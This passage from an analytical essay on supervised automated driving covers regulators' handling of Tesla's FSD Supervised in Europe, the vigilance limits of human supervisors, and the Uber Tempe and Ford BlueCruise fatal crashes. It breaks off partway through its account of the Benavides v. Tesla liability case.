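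Of the four arrangements, only this one guarantees the driver some time to take over. Ten seconds may not be enough for someone absorbed in a film to understand a complicated junction, and the car cannot detect whether a person who rarely drives by hand still does it well. The regulation limits the damage by requiring the car to stop if the driver does not take over, but it cannot prevent a driver from taking over promptly and then making a mistake.

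### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Tesla's driver assistance shows how regulators apply these rules and how far they will bend them. Tesla needs approval to sell such a system in Europe and has usually sought it from the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The RDW approved Tesla's earlier Autopilot system but, according to Reuters' *Why This European Agency That Vetted Tesla's Autopilot Is Concerned* (2016), was uneasy about the name.

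On 10 April 2026 the RDW approved Full Self-Driving Supervised, which can handle most driving tasks on motorways and city streets while a person supervises. Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026) reported that this was the technology's first regulatory approval in Europe. In explaining the decision, the RDW said that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control".

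Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grasp it immediately. Sensors check whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are available. The car warns inattentive drivers, and if they remain inattentive, they temporarily lose the use of the system. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) adds that drivers must complete a tutorial and a quiz before first using it. The quiz is a small test of competence that covers knowledge but not skill. If a driver ignores the alerts, the car returns control of the steering to them, and if they still do not respond, it is designed to make a controlled stop.

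Tesla's system does not fully comply with Regulation 171, although The Next Web described this as an approval under that regulation. Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the approval relies on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, an exemption under which the European Commission examines whether the system is equally safe. The safety group ETSC argued in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to the regulation. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, said the main difference from systems already on the market is that Tesla's does not require the driver's continuous physical participation. Regulators could already approve hands-free driving on motorways, but Tesla's system also works in towns.

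The regulator therefore relaxed the equipment rule but did not change the driver's responsibility. This is defensible if watching a driver's eyes is a better safeguard than checking their hands. But a driver whose hands are in their lap needs longer to correct a sudden swerve than one already holding the wheel, and the RDW's statement does not account for that extra time.

According to the RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads before the approval. The assessment also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. The RDW compared test vehicles with recent Teslas that lacked FSD Supervised, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. If trained staff drove the test vehicles, they may have supervised more carefully than ordinary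 owners would.

In the same explanation, which followed a parliamentary discussion on 16 June, the RDW reported early results: nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but the distance is too short to show much about fatal crashes. At five road deaths per billion kilometres, a typical rate for a safe European country, one would expect only 0.12 deaths over that distance without automation. The RDW had become more cautious. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict monitoring, but in the later explanation it called the system "at least as safe". It now requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

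### A new name and a lower speed margin

Other European regulators had doubts about what the system would let drivers do. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes a Swedish investigator who was "quite surprised" that Tesla allowed the system to exceed speed limits. A Finnish official questioned whether Tesla really intended to permit hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h.

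Germany's transport ministry argued on 6 October 2026 that Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task and the driver remains fully responsible. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Tesla had offered in September to call the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany would in turn support approval across the EU. Tesla still promised on its new German page that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision with minimal intervention, and it kept the old name in the United States.

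Tesla also agreed to lower the maximum margin by which drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November the RDW approved cutting this maximum from 50% to 10%. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, the highest speed falls from 120 to 88 km/h. According to Jakobi, the setting returns to zero whenever the car starts, attention warnings come earlier, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The RDW says the new name will appear on the car's display and in its manual.

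A more accurate name may help a driver judge how closely to watch, but it gives them no more control. The speed setting is different because the driver chooses it deliberately, with plenty of time. It is much easier to justify holding a driver responsible for choosing to speed than for a swerve the software started half a second earlier.

By 2 December, twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval. A committee of member states may vote on EU-wide authorisation on 15 December. Authorisation requires the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals expire after six months. France intends to vote in favour, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026).

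The vote will affect more than one company. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that it will effectively decide whether to allow hands-free driving with system-initiated manoeuvres in towns and on rural roads. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private, with no formal role for safety groups.

### A driver in California and a monitor in Texas

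Tesla's ride services place the human supervisor differently under different laws. In 2025, Tesla launched a "Robotaxi" service in Texas with an employee in the front passenger seat. Electrek's *Tesla's Robotaxis are officially powered by human drivers* describes the software as essentially the supervised system that Tesla sells to car owners. The employee could stop the car with a switch but could not readily steer it around a hazard, which is close to what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring.

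When Tesla expanded to the San Francisco Bay Area that July, it put the human in the driver's seat. Tesla (2026) explained the arrangement in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The company lacked the permits needed to operate autonomous ride services, so it used a charter-party carrier permit, the kind held by chauffeured-car businesses, and had a safety driver supervise a Level 2 system on every ride.

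This was still the case in California when Tesla made the filing on 30 January 2026. By then Tesla had begun removing the monitors from some of its cars in Texas. EVDances' *Tesla's Claim of Imminent Approval* describes the Austin service as a driverless pilot. Texas did not require a state permit when the service began, but a later statute does.

The California filing contains a good argument for having a driver. In December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street. Tesla reported that all its rides that day finished uninterrupted. It credited its software, which treats dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but added that a driver could have overridden the software at any time. A driver can handle situations the designers did not foresee, and usually has time to do so when the car is stopped at a junction.

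Tesla also argued that no further rules were needed to help passengers tell a supervised car from an autonomous one, because a human must be in the driver's seat and the state already licenses the two services separately. Passengers, however, book the ride through an app called Robotaxi. Tesla accepted that they should receive advance notice of Level 2 technology, but opposed making drivers obtain their consent before each use, because the decision to engage such a system lies "within the exclusive province of the driver". That describes a private owner well, but in Tesla's own service the company decides how it expects drivers to use the same controls.

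### Why a manufacturer may prefer Level 2

A Level 2 classification can spare a company some regulation. California requires separate permits for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver, testing them without one and deploying them commercially, and companies that test them there must report to the state. Electrek argues that Tesla avoided the permits to keep from disclosing data that might look bad. Avoiding them does reduce what a company must report, but Electrek is inferring Tesla's motive. Federal rules also require reports of serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, but they cover fewer minor crashes for these systems than for autonomous vehicles.

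The classification also keeps a driver who has a duty to intervene. After a crash, the manufacturer can therefore share the blame with that driver, even if a court finds its design defective.

Being able to blame the driver helps a manufacturer most when it sells the car to a private owner. A ride service that blames its own safety driver may still owe the victim, because employers are generally liable for their employees' careless driving. Avoiding permits therefore explains Tesla's arrangement in California more convincingly than avoiding liability does.

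A manufacturer also has a commercial reason to keep the driver watching. A Level 2 system can operate on difficult roads because the driver is supposed to catch its mistakes, while a Level 3 system may operate only where it doesn't need that help. EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026) compares Tesla's system with Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system Mercedes-Benz launched in Germany in 2022. Drive Pilot lets the driver look away but, according to EVXL, only on mapped motorways, in clear weather and below 60 km/h. Mercedes later obtained approval for a version that can follow other traffic at up to 95 km/h. Tesla's supervised system works on city streets and roundabouts and over a much wider range of speeds.

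Buyers seem to have found Drive Pilot's limits hard to accept. Mercedes reportedly left it out of the updated S-Class, its flagship saloon, in early 2026 because of low demand and high costs, and concentrated on a Level 2 system that could drive in cities. Cars that already have Drive Pilot can still use it where the law allows. The change shows that a company can offer a system that does more of the driving while legally promising less automation. It does not show that liability discourages Level 3, since a feature that works mainly in motorway traffic would be hard to sell under any liability rule.

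Level 2 is an honest label for a system that needs constant supervision, and calling such a system Level 3 would be dangerous. But SAE's levels depend on the role the manufacturer designs for the driver, so the manufacturer has some choice. It can spend money on making a system safe without supervision in a few places, or release a less reliable system almost everywhere and rely on the driver.

### How much of this came from the law

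Evidence from the United States counts against the view that carmakers built cars that need a driver because the treaties demanded one. The country never joined the 1968 convention, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of obtaining approval in advance. General Motors introduced Super Cruise there in 2017, a hands-free motorway system with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. Regulation 171 came seven years later, so it cannot have caused that design.

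The comparison is limited because the United States did join the 1949 convention, which contains almost the same driver rule, and because American traffic and liability law also developed around human drivers. The American systems show that supervised driving could develop without the 1968 text or the UN's monitoring rules, but they cannot show what carmakers would have built in a country without any driver requirement.

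Immature technology explains much of the human's role. In July 2025 Electrek estimated that Tesla's supervised system drove about 500 miles between critical interventions, using data from volunteers, who may not be typical drivers. The software has also changed since. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would have to prevent about 20 serious problems a year, so a careful company would want a person at the wheel even if no statute required one.

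Carmakers also respond to consumer ratings. Euro NCAP, the European vehicle-testing organisation, praised Porsche in *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* for clear information about the system's limits and for blending the car's steering smoothly with the driver's. It also noted that the system warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel and ends assistance if they do not respond. A manufacturer might add better monitoring to earn a good rating or to prevent crashes.

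The law's influence is clearest where one company changes a product for different jurisdictions. The RDW says that the European and American versions of Tesla's software are not directly comparable. Tesla gave the European version a lower speed margin, a new name and a hands-on requirement above 130 km/h because regulators wanted them, and European drivers waited years longer for the system. In the United States, within about a month, Tesla put its human supervisor in the passenger seat in Texas and in the driver's seat in California. State law is the most plausible reason for the difference, though the two services may have differed in other ways, such as the roads they covered.

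The law also determines whether a driver may stop watching. Even if a carmaker built a system good enough to drive unwatched, it might not be able to offer it until a rule such as Regulation 157 allowed the driver to look away. Immature technology is a good reason to have someone watch the road, but it does not explain why that person should be liable for every mistake the system makes. A state could require a supervising driver and still make the manufacturer pay when the software steers the car into a barrier.

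## Why supervising drivers miss hazards, and three crashes that show it

People find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. Psychologists call this kind of sustained attention vigilance, and laboratory studies since the 1940s have found that it declines during long, uneventful watches. Supervising a reliable automated car is this kind of task. The better the car drives, the less there is to notice, and the less likely the driver is to be paying attention when it makes a mistake.

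The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, but they leave people the parts they cannot automate. The operator then has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Vigilance studies suggested that even a highly motivated person could stay attentive to a display on which little happened for only about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date understanding of what the machine has been doing, which takes time to build.

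Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Airlines can send pilots to simulators, but nobody does the same for car owners.

### How drivers behave when the car is reliable

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reviews the evidence on drivers in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe that tested how well people detect hazards in very brief views of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious ones in 57% of trials. In another experiment, half the scenes contained hazards, and people reached 80% accuracy after watching for less than half a second. The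 two experiments differed in other ways, but they suggest that people notice much less when they expect nothing to happen.

Studies on real roads support this. Drivers are more likely to handle phones and other devices, and look away from the road for longer, when they use partial automation than when they drive manually. In one study of a system that required hands on the wheel, drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Later systems that steered for longer without interruption led to considerably more of this behaviour than earlier ones from the same manufacturer, as we would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

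Someone who has watched a car handle the same straight motorway a hundred times has good reason to expect it to do so again, so carelessness alone does not explain why these drivers miss hazards. Their experience misleads them only because it includes few or no examples of the rare situations that the car cannot handle. Watching the road does not fully solve the problem. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard ahead but expected the car to deal with it.

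### How long a takeover takes

A driver who notices a problem still needs time to act. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover time, which is usually measured from a warning, or the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking or steering. The average was about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something that required them to look away.

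At 74.7 mph, the speed of one of the cars described below, a vehicle covers about 90 metres in 2.7 seconds. But a supervising driver may need longer than this average. Many drivers are slower, and a driver's first movement of the wheel may be the wrong one. Many of these experiments also warned participants, whereas a Level 2 driver often has to notice the hazard unprompted, so any time spent looking elsewhere adds to the takeover time.

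In an earlier simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB also cites, drivers responded more slowly to hazards after longer glances away from the road, even though the hazards appeared just after they had looked back. They were driving manually, and the hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision. After glances inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and had no collisions. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

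### Counting the failures that get through

A simple formula combines noticing and acting:

**uncaught failures = failures × (1 − chance of noticing × chance of acting in time)**

The chance of acting in time applies only to failures the driver has noticed. If a driver notices 80% of failures and acts in time on 75% of those, the driver catches 60% of all failures and the other 40% get through.

In this invented example, a manufacturer makes its system ten times more reliable, and drivers respond by paying less attention. Both columns are for the same distance driven.

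| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Share the driver catches | 90% | 50% |
| Harms the driver prevents | 90 | 5 |
| Harms that get through | 10 | 5 |

Half as many people come to harm with the newer system, but the human now prevents 5 harms instead of 90. A law that requires a supervising driver therefore prevents much less harm than it used to, although the driver's legal duty has not changed. This doesn't justify abolishing the duty straight away, because without the driver the newer system would cause 10 harms instead of 5.

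Greater reliability can also increase the number of failures that drivers miss. Suppose the newer system had 20 failures and its drivers caught only 40% of them. They would miss 12, compared with 10 under the older system. The number missed drops only if total failures fall by a larger factor than the share missed rises. Here failures would have fallen fivefold, but the share missed would have risen sixfold, from 10% to 60%.

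The formula treats every failure as equally harmful and ignores accidents that drivers cause by intervening unnecessarily. It is hard to apply mainly because crash records include the failures that drivers missed but seldom the ones they caught.

### Tempe: what the software detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental automated driving system was meant to do all the driving on a fixed route, while an employee supervised from the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

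| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, at times unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
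| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's lane | Too late to steer around; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's lane | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |

The sensors worked, and the system tracked Herzberg until the collision. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this.

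Uber's engineers had limited emergency braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision would take harder braking than the system's normal limits allowed, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when this second began. If the system still could not avoid the crash within its braking limits after that second, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

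The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate how well Volvo's system would have worked, but it suggests that Uber removed a useful safeguard and relied on the operator to replace it.

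### Tempe: the operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information about the driving system. The tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash.

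The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The car was about 107 metres from Herzberg when the system first detected her, and investigators found a clear line of sight. At 44 mph, a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would have needed about 72 metres to stop, including about 50 travelled before braking. A police officer who repeated the approach four nights later could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would have seen Herzberg later, but 194 metres is more than twice the distance needed to stop.

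The operator was therefore not obviously a nominal operator under the four conditions of effective control. She could see the road, had time to act and could take control by braking or steering. She had completed three weeks of training, including practice with motorised dummy pedestrians. But the four conditions describe what a person can do at a given moment, not what people are likely to do after many uneventful trips, which is the subject of vigilance research. She had driven this route in automated mode 73 times.

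Uber had made inattention likely and hard to detect. Its test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two. A second person could have noticed Herzberg or seen that the first was looking at a phone.

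The company also knew that its operators used phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Managers could have checked the inward-facing recordings regularly, but they did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her an award for her performance the previous quarter.

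Uber's testing division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, and Arizona did not require it to apply for permission to test. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which may have been influenced by drugs.

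Many of the remedies were available. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it used two people per car, a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and Volvo's emergency braking alongside its own. Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

### Who faced charges over Tempe

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the prosecutor for Yavapai County, who had taken over the question of Uber's responsibility from the local prosecutor, announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The prosecutor gave little explanation, and the decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's safety culture. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence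 of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since only the person nearest the crash received a criminal sentence. But the concept describes people who had little control, and the operator could have prevented this death by watching the road. The stronger criticism is that Uber also had control, because it could have restored the second operator or reviewed its recordings at any time in the months before the crash. Organisations can be harder to prosecute than individuals, because responsibility for decisions like these is often spread among many employees, so the different outcomes do not prove that prosecutors thought the operator more blameworthy than the company.

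### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

The drivers in the two later crashes were ordinary customers, each in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system for motorways. In each crash, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid a stationary vehicle.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The speed limit was 70 mph. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment, which may explain why he had stopped there.

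BlueCruise monitors the driver's eyes with a camera and gives a warning after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. At 74.7 mph, a car travels about 167 metres in that time. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarts the count. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. The screen would have been showing directions to a charging station. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout and gave no warning.

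Each glance at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices, but the pattern of glances was dangerous. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP gives its top safety ratings only to cars that detect such patterns. Under its standard, looking away for 10 seconds within a 30-second period counts as distraction, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

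A better monitor might not have saved the Honda's driver, because a warning can make a driver glance at the road without paying attention to it. The Ford's system had already warned its driver twice about longer periods of looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. At the second warning, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a straight, lit road. If the Ford's driver had then kept watching the road, he would probably have had time to change lanes, as a driver ahead of him had done, but he turned his attention back to the screen.

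### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the windscreen

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia. According to the police, one had broken down and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both men died; one was standing outside his car and the other was getting out of his. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

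The monitoring system recorded the 23-year-old driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. A single image from its camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators asked a man in the same position in an identical car to look at a phone held there, and the system consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. Its camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen that blocks the driver's view.

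The driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, around twice Pennsylvania's 0.08 limit, and a blood test found the active ingredient of cannabis. Ford had not designed the monitor to detect impairment.

BlueCruise could have limited her speed only if she had chosen to use a feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, and drivers could set that feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The system also allowed hands-free driving through the roadworks because the lanes were still wide enough to meet its requirements.

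Pennsylvania authorities charged her in September 2024 with offences including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. To prove that offence, prosecutors must show that the unlawful driving caused the deaths, so the car's part in the crash could matter to her defence. Her intoxication still makes the case against her much easier than one based on inattention alone.

### Why the Fords did not brake

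Both crashes could have happened without a malfunction. The cars were travelling faster than 65 mph, and above that speed Ford's adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed, does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous.

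Automatic emergency braking remained as a backup, but it acts only when radar and camera data together indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told investigators it did not expect current systems to recognise a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark. In Philadelphia the car first registered the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence. It requested a collision warning for the driver only in the last 0.2 seconds.

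The design therefore depended on the driver to deal with stopped vehicles at high speed, but Ford's manual did not make this clear. It warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and that emergency braking could perform poorly at night, but it did not specifically mention that cruise control would ignore a detected stationary vehicle above 65 mph. The San Antonio driver had a clear view of the road, but his incomplete information about the car limited his effective control. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and the NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity as a factor. But someone can use BlueCruise often and see it slow for moving traffic many times without learning that it ignores stationary vehicles at higher speeds.

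Automatic emergency braking would help even when the driver never looks up. A federal standard that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 requires it to avoid stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph and at least to activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would have reduced a 74 mph impact to about 39 mph. One study of rear-end collisions estimated the risk of serious or fatal injury at 76% for the 74 mph impact and below 1% for the 39 mph impact.

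### Drivers as the cause, companies and regulators as the remedy

The NTSB's synopsis of its findings, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), lists the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each Ford crash. It attributes that failure to distraction and overreliance on automation in San Antonio, and also to alcohol in Philadelphia. The contributing factors include the car's inability to detect the Honda and, in Philadelphia, Ford's failure to integrate its speed controls properly with BlueCruise.

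The NTSB addressed its six new recommendations to federal agencies and Ford, and none to drivers. In three, it asked the federal road safety regulator to require better driver monitoring, recording of data about partial automation, and automatic notification of manufacturers after crashes. In another, it asked the US Department of Transportation for design guidelines. In the other two, it asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions and phones in the line of sight, to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise, and to limit speeding. When the NTSB (2026) announced its findings, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, placed the duty to make the technology safe on manufacturers and federal regulators.

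This is consistent, because identifying a cause and choosing a remedy are different tasks. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil damages cases. It looks for changes that will prevent future crashes, and it considers instructions and warnings to drivers of limited use. A court has to decide who is liable for a crash that has already happened, as a jury did after a Tesla struck two people in Key Largo, Florida.

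### How much the Ford drivers could have done

The strongest evidence against treating the Ford drivers as nominal operators is the finding that both had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. This finding is persuasive for the San Antonio crash. The driver had a clear view for about 12 seconds, the road was lit, at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, and the driver ahead avoided the Honda. A stationary car on an empty motorway can be hard to recognise because its image grows only slowly at first, but 12 seconds is several times the average takeover time in Zhang's analysis.

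The finding is less certain for the Philadelphia crash. At the Ford's speed, the shape of the road gave the driver a clear view of the stopped cars for at most about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A third car ahead of the Ford may have hidden them for part of that time, but investigators could not determine when it changed lanes. Its driver swerved around the stopped cars, then lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB argued that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to react. That is a fair standard for judging someone who chose to speed, but it does not establish that a sober, attentive driver would have avoided the crash at 72 mph.

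### What three crashes cannot establish

Three fatal crashes can show how supervision fails, but not how often. Investigators chose them because people died, so the sample leaves out every time a driver noticed a hazard and braked. The crashes also can't show whether the same people would have crashed without automation. In 2023 more than 12,000 people died in US crashes involving a drunk driver, most of them in cars without hands-free systems, and the Philadelphia driver might have crashed in any car. The Tempe crash is also a weak guide to consumer vehicles, because Uber was testing an unfinished system and paid someone to watch it.

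The wider crash statistics are also unreliable, because manufacturers have to report serious Level 2 crashes only when they learn of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the national total. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically, so the gap partly reflects how well each company detects crashes and cannot show which company's system is safer.

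A fair test would compare crashes per mile among similar drivers on similar roads, with and without partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, came closer when it compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. It found that adding Level 2 did not reduce crash rates, and concluded that such systems are mainly a convenience. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better or worse. The study also measured how driver and machine performed together, not how many of the machine's failures the drivers caught.

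## How courts divide fault between driver and manufacturer

A fatal crash in a supervised car can lead to a criminal prosecution, a civil lawsuit or both. In American cases so far, prosecutors have charged the person in the driver's seat, while victims and their families have often sued the manufacturer as well. The rule that a driver must stay in control matters in both, but in different ways.

### Three uses of the driver's duty

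In a civil case, the rule helps define reasonable care, so a driver who runs a stop sign while the car is steering is at fault like any other driver.

The rule also lets the manufacturer argue in its defence that the driver caused the crash by failing to supervise, and that it had warned drivers to pay attention. The two arguments support each other because the warning repeats what the law already requires.

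In criminal law, the rule affects whom investigators look at first. Offences such as vehicular manslaughter apply to the person driving, and within hours the police may have that person's name, phone and blood sample. To convict a manufacturer, prosecutors would have to trace the death to design decisions made years earlier and usually prove that somebody had a culpable state of mind.

### The Key Largo crash

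*Benavides v. Tesla* is the leading American case on dividing fault for a crash involving partial automation. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. The road is mostly unlit and ends at a T-junction. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had parked a Chevrolet Tahoe beyond the junction and gotten out to look at the sky.

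The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what both sides accepted. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised its speed to 62 mph while the car kept steering itself. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Benavides and seriously injuring Angulo.

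The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, giving only a visual alert.

McGee had more than nominal control of the car. He said he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He could have braked, and he knew that responding to stop signs was his job. But he was less well informed about the car. He thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car.

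### The case against Tesla

Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury hear their claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. These product liability claims did not require proof that Tesla had been careless.

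The plaintiffs identified three design defects.

- Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's manual said that its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. General Motors already used geofencing, which restricts a system to mapped roads, for Super Cruise.
- The driver monitoring system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It relied on hands on the wheel instead of a camera.
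- The car did not brake or sound an alarm for obstacles it had detected.

The evidence on monitoring was the most damaging. In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts". A strikeout locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive after he ignores repeated warnings. McGee had often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's system recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use or give him more training. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, said several measures would have prevented the crash, including a week's suspension after three forced shutdowns.

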